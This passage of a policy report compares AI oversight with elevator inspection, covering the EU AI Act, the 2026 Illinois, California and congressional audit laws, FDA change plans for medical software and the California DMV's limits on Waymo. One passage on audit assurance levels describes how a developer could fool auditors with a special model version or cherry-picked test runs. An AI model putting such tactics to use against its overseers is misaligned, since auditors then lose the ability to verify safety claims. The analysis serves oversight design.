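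National standards bodies send delegates to JTC 21, and many of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. JTC 21 has set up a task group to bring in people from other backgrounds. Companies have much of the necessary expertise, as elevator makers did in 1921. But ASME caps each interest group's share of a safety committee, while the European bodies mostly leave that balance to each country's delegation.

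A more basic criticism is that engineers are poorly placed to decide questions about rights. Samsami cites several legal scholars on this, including Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who examined how the Act's origin in product-safety law affects the protection of fundamental rights. Everyone agrees that a lift's brake should hold the car, and engineers can work out how to test it. But suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 24% of equally qualified women. A technical committee can specify how to measure that gap, but it has no special authority to decide whether the gap is acceptable, which is a question about discrimination.

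The AI Act contains no numerical limit for bias. The obvious solution is for lawmakers to set the limits and for standards to define the measurements. Until lawmakers do so, if the standard also leaves the number out, a vendor that assesses its own tool will choose it. A number that a committee sets after public comment might well be better than the vendor's.

### The dates now in force

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Guidance was late too, and Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that the draft on classification appeared only in May 2026. Under the European Union's Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, the dates are:

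- **December 2, 2027,** instead of August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring.
- **August 2, 2028,** instead of August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products, including lifts.
- **August 2, 2030,** for high-risk systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities.

The Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and made those dates fixed. Companies therefore know when the rules begin, but the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished. At the end of 2026, no company had to put an AI system through the high-risk assessment, so there was no record of how well the assessments work.

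Existing systems get an exemption much like the one for old elevators. A vendor that lawfully sells a hiring tool to one private company before December 2, 2027 can keep selling it to others without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Inspectors still check a 1995 elevator every year against the code of its time, but the exempt hiring tool never had to meet an earlier version of these requirements. The exemption may also discourage improvements, since a vendor could lose it by redesigning its tool to reduce bias. But AI products change so often that many exemptions may not last long.

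### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and most AI agents. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

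Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. The code has less legal force than a harmonized standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. For that reason, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding act, though the Commission still publishes its view on whether the code is adequate.

No notified body has to examine a general-purpose model before release, and the developer receives no certificate. The Commission's AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, but the Act does not require it to do so at fixed intervals. A developer can therefore release new versions every few months without any outside inspection. If a shop builds a refund agent on one of these models, the developer's duties cover only the model, and nobody has to inspect the instructions, tools and spending limit that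 the shop adds.

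## Illinois, California and Congress: the AI audit laws of 2026

The EU's AI Act lets the developer of a general-purpose model release new versions without regular outside inspection. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such inspection, through a yearly audit of the largest developers. California followed in September with a law that designates qualified auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. By December members of Congress had proposed several competing bills, but none had passed. All of these measures would create or certify something like an elevator inspector, but none comes with an agreed technical code for the inspector to apply.

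### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own framework

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Cooley, the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. Most of the law's other provisions, including incident reporting, resemble those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

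Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From January 1, 2028, it must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, while Cooley describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. On either reading, the auditor's main task is to compare what the developer did with what it promised in its framework.

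Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated level. The auditor can ask for the test records and interview the employees who approved the release. If the developer tested only an early version and released a later one, the auditor can report a deviation. But a developer that follows its framework passes the audit even if the stated level is dangerously high.

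The NYU center also points to vague wording in existing frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input," which a developer could hardly violate. The law requires every framework to cover certain topics, including risk thresholds and protection against theft of the model. But violations of precise promises are easier to detect than violations of vague ones, so the audit gives developers some reason to write vaguely.

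If elevators were regulated this way, each owner would write the code for their own building, and the inspector would check whether the owner had followed it. Elevator regulation comes close only for unusual designs, which inspectors check with the help of a maintenance program that the elevator company wrote.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that describes both the Illinois and California bills. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

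The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and generally has to justify the redactions. State officials also receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper found no explicit right in the law for them to see the full one. The regulator may therefore know no more about a failed safeguard than the public does.

Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Even for the smallest company the audit covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. A model can also stay in operation after a poor audit. To operate in Illinois, a large developer does need a current disclosure statement on file with the state, but this requirement is closer to a business registration than to an elevator certificate.

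### California: designated auditors with no guaranteed customers

California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set up the application process, the criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

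The law expressly allows companies to develop, deploy or operate AI in California without hiring an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and reports that the governor signed the law on September 9, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1.

An earlier version was much closer to the elevator system. In June the bill would have created a seven-member state commission with seats for AI businesses, an academic, civil society, workers, the accounting profession and the attorney general. The commission would have written two kinds of standard:

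- **Minimum compliance standards** for judging whether an AI system meets the safety and reliability requirements of state law.
- **Advanced safety standards** for judging whether a system substantially exceeds those requirements and follows emerging best practice.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise to write standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transportation. It pointed out that established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts over many years. This is a fair point, since A17.1 needs a main committee of 29 and more than twenty specialist committees, even though it covers a much narrower field. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that working groups could draft the standards and recommend them to the commission.

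The final law kept the working groups but dropped the commission that would have acted on their advice. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They help the agency identify existing standards, and the agency reports their findings to the legislature. But the agency has no duty to adopt a standard that an AI system must meet.

The June version also made SB 813 take effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405, became law. AB 1405's author planned to turn it into a registry of third-party AI auditors. On July 1 AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the enacted SB 813 no longer depends on it. A registry could have covered ordinary auditors as well as IVOs. Under SB 813 alone, an auditor that loses its designation for misconduct can keep selling audits without it.

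A voluntary system needs some other reason for companies to take part. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance. Fathom sponsored SB 813, which offers only a little legal clarity, because a court may treat an audit as relevant to a lawsuit over harm but not as conclusive. Insurance seems more promising, since an online shop might pay for an audit of its refund agent if its insurer then charged less. But a shop whose agent often makes mistakes has the least reason to volunteer, so voluntary audits will tend to miss the worst systems.

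### Congress: licensed evaluators and emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It developed from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released in June. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates two kinds of check:

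- **Compliance audit.** Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit against their own framework, much as in Illinois.
- **Adequacy assessment.** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

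The second check addresses the main gap in the Illinois law, but it needs a definition of "good enough." Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion a year in benefits, and one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Another evaluator puts the chance at 10%, so the expected loss is $100 billion a year and the model fails.

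Experience would settle that disagreement slowly, because even ten years without a catastrophe would not rule out the higher estimate. An elevator inspector never has to make such an estimate, because the code committee has already decided how safe an elevator must be and translated that into things an inspector can measure.

The July text handles updates better than the Illinois law does. If an IVO concluded that new capabilities or changes to a model had invalidated its earlier findings, it would have to report this within seven days. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification. Such an assessment would resemble the inspection that follows an elevator alteration, except that the developer could put the new version into service before the evaluator finished.

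The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Courts generally could not lift a provisional order before a final one replaced it. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, and willful violators could go to prison.

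Trahan later revised the bill, and rival proposals appeared in the fall. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the revision with two of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Politico also published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The proposals differ as follows:

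| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses | The Secretary of Commerce, in case of imminent catastrophic risk | The bill overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | A new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations | The government | Stronger state laws survive |
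| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside the companies | The government, with emergency powers | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The bill overrides some state laws |

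None of the three congressional proposals was law on December 4, 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was the least finished. Its sponsors released an outline on November 19 and were still asking for comments on it, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

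The proposals are weakest on the standards evaluators would measure against. The July FRONTIER Act relies on its comparison of benefits and risks, and Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require developers to have safety frameworks but leaves open how strict those frameworks must be. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would make the missing standard harder to ignore, because a regulator that must approve or reject a model needs some basis for the decision.

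Requiring approval before release would at least put the burden of delay on the developer. Under an emergency power, the government has to discover the danger and act while people are already using the model. Elevator law provides for both an acceptance inspection before first use and shutdown orders afterward. But if AI models needed prior approval, a slow regulator could delay a harmless or useful one for months, and until there were agreed tests, the regulator would have little basis for its decisions.

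Anthropic's leaked draft is harder to reconcile with the company's earlier statements. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a power to block unsafe releases. The company's framework that month also proposed exploring licenses for evaluators. The draft had no licensing requirement and left the decision to block a model to a court. A court gives developers more protection from a mistaken or political order, but it may be too slow in an emergency. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

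The July FRONTIER text would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, so it could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. The June draft would have overridden state law for only three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July text has no time limit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it net-negative because it overrode so much state law.

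The sponsors want to override state law because they think developers should face one set of rules. That argument would be more persuasive if the state laws conflicted, but so far Illinois, California and New York have passed very similar transparency rules, and a developer that commissions the Illinois audit can use the same report everywhere.

### Inspectors without a code

California published its elevator safety orders in 1916 and required periodic inspections by law in 1917. The AI audit laws require audits before a safety code exists. Three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois audits as premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. Business groups opposing California's AB 1405 described the AI auditing ecosystem in a letter as "virtually non-existent."

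The groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but their description was largely accurate. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." In financial accounting, that phrase refers to a specific body of rules developed over decades, but AI auditors have no such rules yet. TechNet, which signed the California letter, also opposed the commission that SB 813 would have created to write them, partly because it preferred national and international standards to a state's own.

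The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the law would create auditors and methods. Few people will build an auditing firm before it has customers, and the 2028 start date gives firms time to prepare. The center also argued that the Illinois audit is modest enough to begin now, since it checks whether a company follows its own framework and doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be.

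This reply is convincing about auditors but less so about standards. A firm can hire staff and learn to examine records within 18 months. Writing a technical standard requires competing companies and the public to agree, and a deadline does not guarantee agreement. The EU set deadlines for its AI standards and then had to postpone the rules that depended on them. Illinois avoids that problem only by asking the auditor an easier question. The trade groups' objection would apply fully to the adequacy assessments in the July FRONTIER Act.

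The Illinois law could still help produce a code. If the published reports show that several developers released models different from the ones they tested, a standards committee would know to start with a rule about that. Oakes and Dickinson's survey of elevator deaths helped the drafters of the elevator code in much the same way. The reports would help only if the redactions leave enough detail to identify what went wrong.

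### What an audit can establish

An auditor's conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence the auditor can see. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to information that the public cannot see. Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

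1. **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems with limited access, similar to the best outside testing that developers already arrange.
2. **Level 2** gives auditors deeper access to internal information and to how the company operates, so that they rely less on what the company tells them.
3. **Level 3** requires still more access and moves toward continuous checking.
4. **Level 4** is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

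Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels depend on methods that auditors have not yet developed.

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. At Level 1, an auditor could send the model new requests and compare the refusal rate. At Level 2, the auditor could also read the internal test logs to check whether the developer had run the test ten times and reported the best result. Neither auditor could easily rule out that the developer had prepared a special version of the model for the audit, the kind of deception Level 4 is meant to detect.

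Illinois gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, so an audit there could probably go beyond Level 1. But the levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding, not how much the finding matters. An auditor could be nearly certain that a developer followed a framework that permitted far too much risk. New York's elevator audits found the opposite problem, in which some inspectors carelessly applied a detailed checklist. To be useful, an AI audit needs both a demanding standard and a thorough check.

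An audit of a developer also leaves out much of the deployed system, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models do. Fathom compares testing the model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car. If a shop builds a refund agent on the model, the July FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the shop. A California IVO could assess the shop's whole system, but only if the shop asked.

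### When the audited company pays

All three designs let the developer choose and pay its auditor. California allows an IVO to charge reasonable market rates but bars payments that depend on the result. The July FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance audits and forbids the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. An IVO would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which would keep the developer from softening it first.

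These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again, and this pressure is likely stronger for AI than for elevators. A New York elevator inspector who offends one owner can find others among thousands of buildings, but there are roughly five frontier labs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An auditing firm whose only clients are three of these labs, each paying the same fee, would lose a third of its income if one left.

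A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that such pressure can make an inspection system unreliable. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

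The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve alone. Rechecking was possible because a second person could measure the same smokestack against a known limit. Two AI auditors may disagree in good faith about a developer's safeguards, which makes a lenient audit harder to prove. Still, the Gujarat result is a strong reason not to rely on a ban on result-based fees.

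Governments have several alternatives. Anthropic's June framework suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. A state could assign auditors at random and bill the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested a simpler option, government assessors, who might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, given how few labs there are. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favored independent monitors inside the companies. They would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might grow close to the people they watch.

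Government assessors have weaknesses too. Developers can pay far higher salaries, and an agency under political pressure may go easy on a favored company or hard on a disfavored one. But with only about five developers to examine, a government would need so few experts that it could plausibly pay them competitive salaries. For catastrophic risks, government assessment seems a better starting point than a private market in which each auditor depends on two or three clients.

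### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who developed a proposal called "regulatory markets" with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them fast enough. They propose the following division of work:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some harm.
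2. Private regulators apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which sets detailed requirements and checks that the company meets them.
4. The government measures the results and takes away the license of a regulator that falls short.

Unlike an elevator inspector, a private regulator in this scheme writes part of the code it applies. That could solve the problem of missing standards, since several regulators could try different methods at once instead of waiting for a committee to agree on one. The July FRONTIER Act adopts much of this scheme. Applicants for an IVO license would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if technology made those methods obsolete.

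Competition also creates the danger that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. For refund agents, the government could fairly easily sample a thousand refunds from each private regulator's customers, count the wrongful ones and revoke the license of any regulator whose customers exceeded the limit. A regulator could then compete by being cheaper or less intrusive, but not by tolerating more errors.

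For catastrophic risks, there may be no outcomes to count until a catastrophe has happened. The government would have to judge each private regulator by its methods, which requires the expertise that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the July FRONTIER Act and called for verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." But the bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed willful misconduct. Few firms would accept the work without some such protection, since the damages from one lawsuit could exceed everything they own. With that protection, however, the main incentive for IVOs to be careful would have to be the threat of losing their license, and revoking it after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

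Fathom wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

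## Medical software and driverless cars: AI that already needs a permit

Unlike the audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026, American rules for two other kinds of AI already let regulators keep a system out of use if it fails an inspection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical software can go on sale, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars can operate. Both agencies have had to work out what happens to a permit when the software changes.

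### Approval for changes not yet made

By default, a company that significantly changes an authorized medical device has to send FDA a new submission. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces an alternative to an FDA proposal of 2019, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and FDA reviews the two together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

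- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks.

Once FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make the listed changes without asking again. The EU's AI Act exempts some planned changes in a similar way, though often no outsider reviews the plan. An FDA-authorized plan does not give software blanket permission to keep learning by itself, take on new uses or change models without restriction, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

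Colorado has one list of elevator alterations for all owners. The FDA approves a separate list of changes for each product, so the tests can match what the software does. The drawback is that each company drafts its own list, and the agency has to judge each one separately.

### A lung-scan program and its change plan

Fibresolve, made by the California company Imvaria, analyzes CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. Doctors often find the disease hard to identify without a surgical biopsy, which carries risks. The software's output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive."

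FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024 with narrow limits. *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* states that only clinicians qualified in lung disease may use the results, and only for patients over 22 with symptoms and alongside other evidence. The scan's slices can be at most 3 millimeters thick. Clinicians may not use an "Inconclusive" result to rule out the disease.

The limits reflect how uncertain the evidence was. Among 137 test patients with suitable scans, Fibresolve flagged 22 of the 40 who had the disease and 17 of the 97 who did not. A panel of experts working without biopsies found only 8 of the 40, but wrongly flagged about 5 of the others. FDA objected that the company's criteria for success favored the software, and noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018. It concluded that Fibresolve offered a "small probable benefit" and required another study on modern scans after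 release.

In November 2025 FDA (2025) cleared Fibresolve again, this time with a change plan. The agency's FDA database entry shows that the review took a little over four months. The plan lets Imvaria do three things:

1. Change the architecture of the model.
2. Train it on new data.
3. Add information other than images, as long as the software still uses the scan.

Each new version has to perform at least about as well as the one before it, in the same kinds of statistical tests Imvaria used for the original. Imvaria needs a new clearance if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that makes a major change to the intended use. Selling the changed software without one would violate federal law.

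The first permission lets Imvaria replace the core of its product and run the tests itself, whereas in Colorado a new elevator controller triggers a complete acceptance inspection. Such a broad permission is defensible mainly because the product's job stays the same and the correct diagnoses are known. Surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of the 300 patients in the full test set, which leaves little room for the tests to overstate a new model's accuracy.

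Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report what happened when Imvaria used the plan. Version 2 combines the old network with a new one that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of those is missing, the software falls back on version 1. Tested on the same 300 patients, the two versions compared as follows:

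| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the disease, of 83 patients who had it | 34 | 37 |
| Wrongly flagged it, of 217 who did not | 29 | 26 |

The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. Imvaria only had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1, and it did so easily. The company's chief executive co-wrote the paper. The paper describes the plan as part of the original authorization, but FDA's records show that Imvaria added it in 2025.

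A ten-point margin could let small losses add up over several updates, because each version only has to be nearly as good as the last. Imvaria's tests guard against this by also requiring each version to show that it finds more than 30% of cases and correctly clears more than 80% of the other patients. With 83 patients, showing "more than 30%" at the usual 5% significance level takes about 33 correct detections, only one fewer than version 1 made. An AI code that allowed planned updates would need a fixed minimum like this as well as a comparison with the previous version.

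Reusing one test set is harder to fix. If Imvaria scores many candidate models on the same 300 patients and releases the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck. Inspectors can repeat an elevator's load test for decades without this problem because the brake does not adapt to the test weights.

### Few plans, and little monitoring

Most AI medical devices have no predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The number is growing in radiology, the field with the most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology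 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025.

These figures count plans, not the updates that companies have made under them. An update that follows its plan needs no new submission, so it presumably leaves no new clearance for researchers to count. Fibresolve is a documented case of a plan in use, but it is unknown how common such cases are.

The low uptake has several possible explanations. A plan can cover only changes that the company foresees when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. Preparing a plan also costs money, which a company that rarely updates its software has little reason to spend. Inexperience is probably not the main barrier, since Dabek and colleagues found that companies with varying regulatory experience could obtain plans.

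The radiology review found that the public summaries of these plans did not mention continuous monitoring after release or any drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans, much of which companies keep confidential, may contain such details, but a hospital that relies on the public summary cannot tell whether they do.

FDA's database of adverse events does not reliably capture a gradual loss of accuracy because, as *AEGIS* explains, no one has to report it. Suppose a program that finds 55 of every 100 patients with a disease slips to 45 after hospitals buy new scanners. Each additional miss looks like the misses already disclosed on the label, and no single doctor sees enough cases to notice the change. An annual inspection would catch the decline if the inspector ran the software on recent cases with confirmed diagnoses, but medical AI devices do not need an annual certificate.

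The evidence before release is often thin too. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, meaning whether they helped patients, HealthDay (2026) reported. In an earlier study of 950 devices, 60 accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of them within a year of authorization, according to MedTech Dive. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. This does not prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that skip it may be less careful in other ways. But the early timing of the recalls suggests that many of the faults were present when FDA authorized the devices.

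### No authorized generative device

The devices FDA has authorized do narrow jobs, and their makers generally lock the model after authorization. A program that kept learning from each hospital's patients would depart from that practice. Generative AI, which produces text or images and powers today's chatbots, has not gone through the ordinary process either. In September 2026, no medical device on the American market used it "in a regulated way," according to MedTech Dive. FDA had published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August (FDA, 2026), but it was still planning its policy in November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

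A few generative products can still reach patients before authorization through TEMPO, an FDA pilot program that lets the agency learn from their use. *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the health news site STAT, names products from Cadence and Limbic as participants.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). There is a good argument for this, because nobody can test in advance everything a chatbot might tell a patient. However, monitoring has the weakest record of any part of the present system, and FDA would be relying less on a premarket check that works moderately well and more on monitoring it has yet to build.

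### California's permits for driverless cars

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing a self-driving car with a safety driver, testing it without one, and deploying it for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Each agency can suspend or revoke the permission it grants.

In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, which took Cruise's driverless cars off every public road in the state. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her as it pulled over.

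The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it, as it did to Waymo in 2026. Waymo had already faced one freeway restriction after its cars entered construction zones in May. It took corrective steps, but in the fall three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that another Waymo car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

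On November 11 the DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The order covered both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It became public only on November 17. Waymo then voluntarily stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

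City service continued. Waymo could keep testing on freeways with trained specialists aboard, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The testing matters because the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which it could hardly do without driving on freeways.

How much evidence the DMV should require is less obvious. The corrective steps after May evidently did not work for long, if at all. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it encounters. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an incursion, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Simulation could supply many of these, but the DMV would then have to judge whether the simulated closures resemble real ones.

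### Waymo's 82%

The DMV restricted Waymo, whose overall safety record looks very good. Waymo calculated that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

In its published studies, Waymo calculates its cars' crash rate per mile driven, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. It compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police crash records and traffic data. The estimate includes an allowance for unreported crashes, since many minor ones are never reported to the police.

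The main criticism is of this human benchmark. Waymo chose the method, and the result depends on how many unreported crashes the benchmark assumes and how well it matches the roads and times of day Waymo's cars drive. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. But an 82% reduction leaves Waymo's crash rate at 18% of the human one, so the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage. The 82% figure may well be too generous, but it is much less likely that Waymo's cars are as dangerous as the average human driver on the roads where they drove most of those miles.

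The figure also doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths, or how safe they are on freeways. Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of the miles were presumably on city streets. Cars with a good average there could still have a serious fault around freeway construction, where a single mistake could kill a road worker.

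The ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers take human-driven cars on the freeway instead and Waymo is safer than those drivers there too. The DMV's decision is still reasonable, because the fault was specific, it had returned after an attempted fix, and the company's figures did not cover it.

### Recalls and software updates

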